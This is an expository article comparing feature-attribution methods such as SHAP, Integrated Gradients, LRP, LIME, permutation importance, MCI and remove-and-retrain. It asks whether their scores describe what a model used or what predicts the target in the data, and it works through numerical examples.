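# Whether feature attributions that explain a model's outputs also reveal what predicts the target in the data

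## Two questions that one feature score is asked to answer

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a given input by giving each feature (input variable) a number for its contribution to that output. A clinician may use these numbers to see why a model rated one patient as high-risk. A medical researcher may use the same numbers to learn about patients rather than the model, such as which measurements go with the disease.

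The two questions can have different answers even when there are only two features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the target $Y$ equals the feature $X_1$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The other feature, $X_2$, is $X_1$ plus noise with variance 0.1. A sparse model, which is penalised for every feature it uses, will give $X_2$ a weight of zero, so a score for what the model used must also be zero for $X_2$. Yet $X_2$ alone could explain about 91 per cent of the variance in $Y$, so it would be a serious mistake to conclude from the zero score that $X_2$ is not worth measuring.

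### Features, target, model and data

This section defines its terms using a bike-sharing data set that Ewald and colleagues also use. It holds 731 daily records with 12 features, including temperature, season and wind speed, written $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$. The target $Y$ is the actual number of bikes people rented that day. A learner, or learning algorithm, takes the records and returns a fitted model $f$, a fixed function from features to a prediction $f(X)$. A loss $L(Y, f(X))$ measures the error of each prediction, for instance as the squared difference, and the model's risk is its average loss over the whole population. The learner in their example is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On held-out days, the forest had a root mean squared error of 623 rentals and explained 90 per cent of the variance.

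The data-generating process is the mechanism that produces the features and target together. Here that means weather, working weeks and the habits of cyclists. One can write it as $Y = f_{\text{true}}(X) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise, but nobody can observe $f_{\text{true}}$ outside simulations. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction from the features is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the mean of $Y$ among all cases with the same feature values. A fitted model approximates this function with varying accuracy.

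### How the main methods compute a score

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods that score a single case. The oldest of these for neural networks takes the gradient: the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, at the input in question. A derivative only describes tiny changes, so a feature that moved the output a long way can still score near zero if the output has since levelled off. Integrated Gradients gets round this by choosing a reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

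$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left[\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\bigr)\,dt\right]\cdot (x_i - x'_i).$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference to be explained.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a neural network's output value backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Under its basic rule, each unit divides the value it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation, so the total stays the same at every layer.

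LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs near the original input. The coefficients of the linear model are the feature scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In attribution the players are the $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in the set $S$ to go on. The score of feature $i$ is

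$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The term in the large brackets is what $i$ adds to a team $S$ that is already there. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of a feature over all orders of arrival. SHAP, the framework through which most practitioners meet these values, computes or approximates them for many kinds of model.

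For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, take the input $(1, 1)$, and replace any absent feature by 0. Then $v$ is 0 for the empty set, 0 for either feature alone and 1 for both together. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each feature averages $\tfrac{1}{2}$ over the two orders. If the stand-in for an absent $x_1$ is 1 instead of 0, $x_1$ adds nothing in either order, because its stand-in equals its real value, and the scores become 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The model and input are the same in both calculations, but the scores differ because "absent" is defined differently. Every Shapley score depends on such a definition. Observational and interventional Shapley values differ in whether the stand-ins reflect the correlations between features.

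For a linear model, the interventional kind, which ignores those correlations, is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). In the opening example, a case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 2.1$ gets scores of 2 and 0.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, scores a feature over a whole data set. The analyst shuffles the column of values for feature $j$, leaves the model as it is, and measures how much the loss rises:

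$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr],$$

with $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ for all the others. In the opening example, shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling $X_2$ raises it by nothing, since the model never looks at $X_2$.

The methods for single cases use only $f$ and an input, so the real outcome $Y$ affects their scores only through what the model learned in training. Replacing every recorded outcome with a random number after training would leave the gradients, the LIME coefficients and the Shapley values of $f(x)$ unchanged. Permutation importance does use $Y$, but it measures how much one fixed model relies on a feature to predict $Y$, which is why the near-copy still scores zero.

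### What did the model use, and what predicts the target?

The first question is what the model used. This is model reliance, or how much the output or the accuracy of one fitted model depends on a feature. The second question is what predicts the target. This is predictive structure, or which features, alone or together, carry information about $Y$ in the population. In principle, a person could answer the second question without training any model.

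A good way to separate the two questions is to ask what a score of zero would mean. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) builds a framework on this. A feature is null in the functional sense if $f$ gives the same output whatever value the feature takes. It is null in the plain statistical sense if it is independent of $Y$, and null in the conditional sense if it adds no information about $Y$ once all the other features are known. These two statistical senses correspond to a feature's stand-alone importance and its unique importance. The near-copy $X_2$ is null in the functional and conditional senses but not in the plain statistical sense. The paper also lists a causal sense, which the others do not settle. A feature is null in this sense if intervening on it would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

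The model ignores the near-copy even though it predicts the target, but a model can also rely on features that don't predict the target. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*, written for environmental researchers, includes a model trained on a small data set with extra columns of pure noise. The model fitted its training data very well but did worse on new data, and the attribution method gave noticeable importance to features with no connection to the process that generated the outcome. Those scores described the model correctly, because it did use the noise.

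### One model, one learner, or the process behind the data

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, distinguishes three things an analysis can be about. Model importance concerns how one fixed model uses its features. Learner importance, an intermediate level that is easy to miss, concerns how much an algorithm's models would rely on a feature on average if the algorithm were refitted on many new training sets of the same size. Importance at the level of the data-generating process concerns the best possible predictor, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ under squared loss, which is a property of the population rather than of any algorithm.

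Suppose two laboratory instruments measure the same blood marker, each with its own small error, and a learner that predicts a disease can keep only one feature. On one training sample it happens to keep instrument A, so A has all the importance in that model and B has none. Over many training samples it keeps each instrument about half the time, so the two are equally important at the level of the learner. At the level of the data-generating process, either instrument predicts the disease nearly as well as both together, so removing one barely worsens prediction. These three descriptions of instrument B differ, but all are correct, and each can fairly be called "feature importance."

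The top two levels are also hard to tell apart in practice. Nobody has the best possible predictor, so an analyst has to approximate it with a strong learner, by searching over many types of model or combining them. Burk and colleagues concede that this is very similar to measuring learner importance but takes more computation. The same code and output can serve both purposes, and the difference is how close the analyst is willing to assume the learner is to the best possible predictor.

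### Auditing a model and learning from it

Which level matters depends on who is asking. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) separate model audit from scientific inference, and blame much of the controversy over attribution methods on mixing the two. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against a standard she already has, such as a law or a set of known answers. She may care how it behaves on combinations of features that never occur in reality. A scientist trusts the model, at least provisionally, because she hopes to learn something new from it.

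The auditor might be a reviewer at a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. A refused applicant wants to know why she was refused and what she would have to change. Chen and colleagues use this case, in which the bank's own model is clearly what needs explaining. If that model ignores an entry on the form, telling the applicant that the entry counted against her would be false, even if the entry predicts default well among borrowers in general.

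Freiesleben and colleagues describe a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She has records from Portuguese schools with 32 attributes per pupil, and first fits a straight line. It predicts a maths grade of 10.46 (out of 20) for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each further point in Portuguese, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the assumptions behind the line hold, the 0.77 describes pupils, and she needs no attribution method to interpret it. She then trains a neural network on all the features, and the mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of the network's weights corresponds to anything in a school. To learn about pupils from the network, she has to analyse it as a whole, from outside, so it matters whether her method explains the network's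 outputs or reveals what predicts maths grades in the data.

A scientist can take on both roles in turn, since she should audit a model before she trusts it. Some people want both answers from one analysis. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) give the example of HIV research, in which investigators want to predict how susceptible a virus is to neutralisation by antibodies and to identify the parts of its genetic sequence that are associated with susceptibility. They call a feature's importance to the fitted model extrinsic and its importance in the population intrinsic.

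### One plot, read both ways

The distinction is simple to state, but people keep losing it, partly because the standard chart doesn't mark it. That chart, the SHAP summary plot, has one row per feature and one dot per person. A dot's colour shows the person's value for that feature, and its horizontal position shows how far the feature moved the model's output for that person. The features with the largest average effect are usually at the top. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* predicts calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, and the top rows of its plot are age, sex and high blood pressure. The paper limits the ranking to the output of its fitted model and warns that related predictors may share credit. But a reader who sees "age" at the top of a chart about heart disease will probably take it as a fact about the disease rather than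 the model.

Other medical papers treat SHAP results as facts about patients. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* calls SHAP's global summary "population-level feature importance", and *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says SHAP is valuable for identifying risk factors in neurodegenerative disease. One way to test this interpretation is to change the model and keep the data the same. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) shows SHAP rankings from four different models of the same Boston housing data, and the rankings differ meaningfully. Because the data are the same, at most one of the four rankings can match the order of importance in the data.

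The term "feature importance" adds to the confusion because its meaning has shifted from a feature's role in the real phenomenon to its role in the predictor. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) traces the term to classical statistics, where ranking features was a step towards a simpler model that was more likely to describe a real phenomenon. Breiman argued for judging models by how well they predict, with much less concern for the process behind the data, and permutation importance developed from that approach.

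Success stories make the two questions harder to tell apart. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that LRP, applied to a classifier of cars and horses, highlighted a photographer's watermark, and that the watermark occurred with only one of the classes. *Feature salience* (2026) describes how those two findings merged into a persuasive story about what LRP can reveal, and argues that developers and users widely believe strongly scored features to be informative about the target. That belief happened to be right in the watermark case, so the case cannot show which of the two questions LRP was answering.

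Many applied papers do warn that SHAP values are not causal effects. The warning is correct, but it doesn't address whether the values describe the data as well as the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats the distinction between model and world as separate from the one between correlation and causation, so a paper can respect either and still overlook the other. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, is an example. It states that its SHAP values measure association within the model, and that a high score does not prove that changing the variable would change the outcome. It also notes that several of its predictors are correlated. It then offers the eight predictors its model kept as a practical guide to which data clinics should collect. That advice is not a causal claim, but it is a claim about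 which measurements carry information on the outcome. In the opening example, the same reasoning would have told a clinic not to collect $X_2$.

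## What it means for a feature to be predictive

The noisy copy $X_2$ in the opening example predicts the target on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. So "What predicts the target?" can mean several questions, each with its own numerical answer.

### The predictive value of a set of features

All of these numbers can come from one quantity. Let $S$ be a set of features and let $R^*_S$ be the lowest expected loss that any function of those features can reach. Without features, the best anyone can do is guess the same constant every time, with expected loss $R^*_\varnothing$. The predictive value of $S$ is the fall in the best achievable error when $S$ is known:

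$$v(S) = R^*_\varnothing - R^*_S.$$

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) bases its definitions of importance on this quantity and uses it as the benchmark in a simulation study. The quantity depends on the population and the loss but not on any learner, because the minimum is over all possible functions. Adding a feature to the set never lowers it, since a function can ignore the added feature.

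Under squared loss, the best constant guess is the mean of $Y$ and the best prediction from $S$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$. The predictive value is then the variance of the best predictions, $v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$. For the noisy copy, whose noise has variance 0.1, the best prediction of $Y$ is $X_2/1.1$. Its variance is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, the 91 per cent in the opening example.

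The choice of loss matters because, under squared loss, a feature has predictive value only if the target's mean depends on it. Suppose a shop's daily takings have the same average in summer and winter but vary twice as much in summer. Season then has a predictive value of zero under squared loss, although it is associated with takings. Cross-entropy loss evaluates the whole predicted distribution, so season would have a positive value under it. With that loss, $v(S)$ is the mutual information between $X_S$ and $Y$, which is zero only when the two are independent. The worked cases below use squared loss.

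### Four definitions of importance

Write $N$ for the set of all features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define four kinds of importance for a feature $j$:

- **Stand-alone importance** is $v(\{j\})$, the gain from knowing $j$ and nothing else.
- **Unique importance** is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$, the gain from adding $j$ when all the other features are known.
- **Shapley importance** is the average gain from adding $j$ over all orders in which the features could arrive. The formula is the one for Shapley values in the previous section, but the quantity shared out is now the best achievable accuracy in the population and not a model's output for one case.
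- **Structural importance** is a yes or no. It is "yes" if the best predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ needs $j$, meaning that no function of the other features gives the same predictions. Only combinations of feature values that can occur in the population count.

Under squared loss, the best predictor needs a feature exactly when the feature's unique importance is above zero. Whether the predictor needs a feature is still worth knowing separately from the size of that importance, because a needed feature can have tiny unique importance.

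The three numerical definitions agree only in special cases, such as when the features are independent and their effects are additive. Analysts have to estimate all of them from data, for instance by refitting the model without a feature (LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out) or by dividing a fitted model's accuracy among the features (SAGE).

### Four cases with numbers

In the opening example, $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$, with $v(\{X_1\}) = 1$, $v(\{X_2\}) = 0.91$ and $v(\{X_1, X_2\}) = 1$. $X_2$ has no unique importance because $X_1$ already determines the target. Although $X_1$ *is* the target, its unique importance is only 0.09, because $X_2$ alone reaches 0.91. Shapley importance averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. $X_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.09 if it comes second, so it gets 0.55, and $X_2$ gets the remaining 0.45.

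Let $Y$ be the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, so that $Y$ is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing one coin leaves the probability that $Y = 1$ at one half, so each coin has zero stand-alone importance. The two coins together determine $Y$, so knowing both removes all of its variance, which is 0.25. Each coin therefore has a unique importance of 0.25 and a Shapley importance of 0.125.

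Yasenov and Adams-Cohen take independent standard normal features $Z$ and $W$ and let $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero. A third feature, $Q$, is a proxy for $Z$ that has correlation $\rho$ with it but plays no part in producing $Y$. None of the three predicts $Y$ alone, because the sign of $Z$'s effect depends on $W$ and the sign of $W$'s effect depends on $Z$. When $Z$ and $W$ are both known, the predictive value is 1. When only $W$ and $Q$ are known, the best prediction is $\rho Q W$, which has variance $\rho^2$, so the predictive value is $\rho^2$. The unique importances of $Z$, $W$ and $Q$ are therefore $1 - \rho^2$, 1 and 0.

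Shapley importance still gives $Q$ some credit. $Q$ adds something in only one of the six orders in which the features can be added, $W$, $Q$, $Z$. It adds $\rho^2$ there, so its average is $\rho^2/6$. The same calculation gives $\tfrac12 - \rho^2/3$ for $Z$ and $\tfrac12 + \rho^2/6$ for $W$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that the credit for $Q$ is not an error, because $Q$ helps anyone who has $W$ but not $Z$.

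Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and the best predictor of the target is their average, $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. Together they have a predictive value of 0.95, and either one alone has 0.90. Each therefore has a unique importance of only 0.05, although the best predictor uses both equally. If the correlation rises to 1, the features become exact duplicates, so their unique importance falls to zero and the structural answer is "no" for each. An analyst who dropped every feature with zero unique importance would then drop both and lose everything that predicts the target.

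The table collects the results, with $\rho = 0.9$ in the third case.

| Case | Feature | Stand-alone | Unique | Shapley | Does the best predictor need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | $X_1$ | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | Yes |
| | $X_2$ (the copy) | 0.91 | 0 | 0.45 | No |
| Exclusive-or | Either coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Yes |
| $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$ | $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 | Yes |
| | $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.635 | Yes |
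| | $Q$ (the proxy) | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | No |
| Redundant pair | Either feature | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | Yes |

The right measure of importance depends on the decision. If a clinic can afford only one cheap test, it should use stand-alone importance, and the noisy copy is an excellent choice by that measure. A clinic that already collects everything else and is considering one more test should use unique importance, because the copy would add nothing to what it has. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley importance for dividing credit among several correlated measurements of the same underlying thing.

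### Why one score cannot report both kinds of association

Ewald and colleagues distinguish three ways a feature can be associated with the target: unconditionally, given all the other features, and given a chosen set $G$ of them. These correspond to three questions a doctor might ask about a biomarker in a panel: whether it is associated with the disease, whether the best possible prediction requires it, and whether two cheaper markers could replace it.

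They conclude that no importance score can give insight into more than one of these at a time. As the table shows, a score that detects unconditional association has to be zero for the coin and above zero for the noisy copy, whereas one that detects association given all the other features has to be above zero for the coin and zero for the copy.

Shapley importance scores alone don't show whether the best predictor needs a feature. A feature's score is above zero whenever it improves prediction in at least one order of adding the features, so the copy, the coin and the proxy $Q$ all have positive scores. The best predictor needs the coin but not $Q$, yet the coin scores 0.125 and $Q$ scores 0.135.

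Reporting both stand-alone and unique importance would distinguish the copy (0.91 and 0) from the coin (0 and 0.25). It would still not show that $Q$ is useful, because $Q$ scores zero on both and helps only when $W$ is known and $Z$ is not. For $Q$, the analyst has to specify the set $G$. Whether a feature is predictive can depend on that set even when the extra features are irrelevant. For example, if an unrelated third coin is added to the exclusive-or case, the first coin is associated with $Y$ given the other two coins but not given the third coin alone.

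### A score designed for questions about nature

One response is to decide what a scientist would want from a score and then find the formula that provides it. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) do this in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* for what they call the "natural" scenario, such as a scientist's search for genes related to a disease.

They object that Shapley importance penalises thorough measurement. Suppose there are three independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the target is yes when $f_1$ and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are yes. If mutual information measures predictive value, the Shapley importances are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. If three exact duplicates of $f_1$ are added, each of the four copies scores 0.15, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and become the top features. A biologist who measures many substances from one biochemical pathway because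 they suspect it is involved would push all of those substances down the ranking.

Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI) replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\mathrm{MCI}_j = \max_{S \subseteq N}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

To compute it, an analyst fits two models for each subset of the other features, one without $j$ and one with $j$ added, and records the improvement in accuracy. The score is the largest improvement. In the yes-or-no example, $f_1$ scores 0.75 and each of the others 0.25, with or without the duplicates, because some subsets contain no copy of $f_1$. In the four cases above, the noisy copy scores 0.91, each coin 0.25, and each member of the redundant pair 0.90. $Z$ and $W$ score 1, and their proxy $Q$ scores 0.81.

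In the published version, Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021) derive the formula from three requirements. A feature's score must be at least its unique importance. Removing other features from the data must never raise it. The score must also be the smallest that meets the first two requirements. To prove the formula, let $S$ be the set of features to which $j$ adds the most. If every feature outside $S$ except $j$ is removed, the gain from adding $j$ to $S$ is its unique importance, so its score in this smaller data set must be at least that gain. By the second requirement, restoring the removed features cannot lower the score. Any acceptable score is therefore at least the maximum gain, and the third requirement sets the score equal to that maximum.

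MCI is never smaller than a feature's stand-alone, unique or Shapley importance, but the scores do not add up to the total predictive value. MCI is 0.91 for the noisy copy and 1 for the original, although their combined predictive value is only 1, so MCI cannot be used to divide credit among features.

Stand-alone importance is also unaffected by duplicate features and takes far less computation than MCI. The two are equal if features always contribute less the more others are known, so MCI can do better only where features work together. The experiments fit this. Catav and colleagues generated a target $3A + 2B + C$ and gave the methods 12 noisy copies of $A$, four of $B$ and one of $C$. Shapley values reversed the true order of importance because they split $A$'s credit among its 12 copies. MCI and stand-alone importance both got the order right.

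MCI and stand-alone importance each ranked 50 genes using data from 571 breast cancer patients. Ten of the genes had known links to the disease. Both methods' top three genes were among those ten, and the quality of the two rankings differed at only one of five cut-offs. In a test with a three-way version of exclusive-or, stand-alone importance was zero for every feature, while MCI identified the three that mattered. MCI's score for one of those three did not fall when noisy copies of that feature were added.

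### Objections to taking the maximum

The most obvious problem is computation time. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and sampling only some of them can miss the best one, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022) ran an exact computation on the breast cancer data for one hour, and it processed 19 features.

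They also found that MCI underrates features that are correlated and interact. In their simulation, four features individually contribute equally to the target, but the first two, which are correlated, also have a joint effect. MCI still scored all four about the same. To pick up the joint effect, the comparison set for the first feature has to include the second, but the second already carries part of the first's information, which shrinks the gain.

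The most serious objection is that MCI can credit features that have nothing to do with the target. Janssen and colleagues report that Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), the last of whom co-invented MCI, showed this theoretically in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*. The paper argues more broadly that some essential properties of importance scores cannot all hold at once.

A simulation by Janssen and colleagues shows how the credit arises. An unobserved signal $s$ drives the target. One feature, $x_3$, is the sum of $s$ and a much larger quantity, $x_2$, which is independent of the target. Alone, $x_3$ explains only about a tenth of the variance of $s$, but subtracting $x_2$ from $x_3$ recovers $s$ exactly. Using $x_2$ alongside $x_3$ therefore greatly improves prediction of the target, and MCI credits $x_2$ with that gain. In the simulation, $x_2$ and a fourth variable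 that helps to produce it received more than half of the total importance. Features like $x_2$ are called suppressors.

Whether this is a fault depends on which association the scientist wants to find. $x_2$ does improve prediction once $x_3$ is known, and a feature gets a high MCI score if it improves prediction when added to at least one set of other features. But a scientist who takes a high score to mean that a feature is related to the disease will be wrong about $x_2$. MCI was meant for scientists who read scores this way, so the objection seems strong.

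Janssen and colleagues propose ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) instead. To score a feature, UMFI removes the information the other features share with it, then measures how much the feature adds to what remains. Removing what $x_3$ shares with $x_2$ leaves only $s$, and $x_2$ adds nothing to $s$, so its score is zero. The method needs roughly one comparison per feature and handled about 4,000 features in an hour.

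On the breast cancer data, they also shuffled the values of the 40 genes without known links, so that these genes carried no information. UMFI, using linear regression to do the stripping, gave 39 of the 40 a median score of zero. MCI scored all 40 above zero. This is probably an estimation error, since the true MCI of a shuffled gene is zero, but the largest of many noisy differences will nearly always be positive. However, UMFI's scores varied more between runs than MCI's, and on a hydrology data set with heavily overlapping features, neither of the two stripping methods they tried could remove the overlap.

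### Why predictive does not mean causal

All these scores are calculated from $v$, which depends only on how features and target vary together in the population as it is. A causal question is about what would happen if somebody changed a feature. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who finds that certain symptoms go with a disease. The symptoms may be excellent predictors, but treating them does not affect the disease. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't answer the causal question. Suppose $X$ affects $Z$, which affects $Y$. Then $X$ and $Y$ are associated, and the association disappears once $Z$ is known. The same pattern appears if $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and as Janssen and colleagues point out, observational data alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements. $X$ could have the same stand-alone, unique and Shapley importance in both, but changing $X$ would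 change $Y$ only in the first. To find out which arrangement holds, a scientist needs an experiment or prior knowledge of the causes.

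## What it means to explain a model's output well

A good explanation of a model's output names whatever the model used, even if that was noise. Such explanations are hard to check because people use attribution methods when they don't know what the model used. Researchers therefore test whether the scores have certain formal properties, or they alter the input and see what happens. Some of the best-known alteration tests measure what predicts the target, although people use them to judge explanations of a model.

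### Scores that add up to the output

A method has completeness if its scores always sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of reference inputs. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single reference input, and SHAP usually uses the training data. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and its average prediction for past applicants is 55 per cent, complete scores must add up to 15 percentage points.

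Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and reference $(0, 0)$. The output and its gradient are 0 everywhere on the straight line between these points, so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. Shapley values with the same reference are also zero, because whichever feature is changed from 0 to 1 first raises the output by 1, the other lowers it by 1, and averaging over both orders cancels these changes. The scores add up correctly, yet setting either feature alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

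### The deletion test

The deletion test checks a feature ranking by experiment. The analyst replaces the top-ranked features of an input with neutral values, such as grey pixels, runs the same model again, and records how far the output falls. Repeating this with more and more features gives a curve, which drops quickly if the explanation is good. In the opening example, where a sparse model uses $X_1$ and ignores its noisy copy $X_2$, deleting $X_1$ reduces every prediction to a constant and deleting $X_2$ changes nothing, so the test correctly identifies $X_1$ as the feature the model used.

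The weakness is that a half-grey image is unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of the intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still there, but the first network couldn't use it in that form. A steep deletion curve may show only that a model performs badly on images with grey patches.

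### The impossibility theorem

People often want to know what a model would do if one feature were slightly different. A borrower who was refused a loan may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may ask whether a watermark affects the output at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

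The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

In an example with one feature, the reference value is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Between these values, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, but raising the applicant's value slightly increases A's output and decreases B's. A third model's output rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. Its score is 0, although its output is changing faster at the applicant's value than that of A or B. The same problem arises with many features when a model uses only one of them, because linearity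 and completeness together fix that feature's score at the model's output minus its baseline average.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the case being explained, and the baseline must put some weight nearby but outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a variety of piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and the scores do recover a linear model's behaviour.

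Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Suppose the rule is meant to flag models that respond to a feature, and it flags every such model with a probability of at least 80 per cent. Then it must also flag some unresponsive models about 80 per cent of the time, which is no better than flagging models at random at that rate.

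This is a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and checked the scores against answers found by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

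Complete scores seem to have been meant only to divide up a difference from a baseline, but people also use them to infer what a small change would do, which is a different question. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

They advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and watch the output. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a response of 1 per cent more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach only suits questions about a few features.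 To measure the response to infinitesimal changes, the gradient is enough.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different repair for the deletion test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, say half, with the average colour.
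3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, keeping the original labels.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method scores.

They did this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed, and trained five new models each time. Because the new models are trained on images with grey patches, the patches themselves no longer cause a collapse. But retraining also changes what the test measures. In the opening example, a new model trained without $X_1$ learns to use $X_2$ and explains 91 per cent of the variance. The 9 per cent lost is the unique importance of $X_1$ in the data, whereas the original model would have lost everything. ROAR refits the model without whole sets of pixels, just as LOCO refits it without single features.

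Hooker and colleagues' toy experiment in support of ROAR illustrates the change of question well. They generated 16 features that shared a source of noise, but only the first four also contained a signal $z$ that determined the label. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without the signal at the top. Deleting those 12 quickly reduced the fixed model's accuracy, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that deletion without retraining was misleading.

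However, least squares gives weight to those 12 features because they help to subtract the shared noise from the other four, so the deletion test correctly showed that the fixed model depended on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another, so ROAR also correctly showed that the target could be predicted without the 12.

In ROAR's tests on photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. If ROAR measured how well a method explains a model, these results would be strong evidence that the first three methods explain models poorly.

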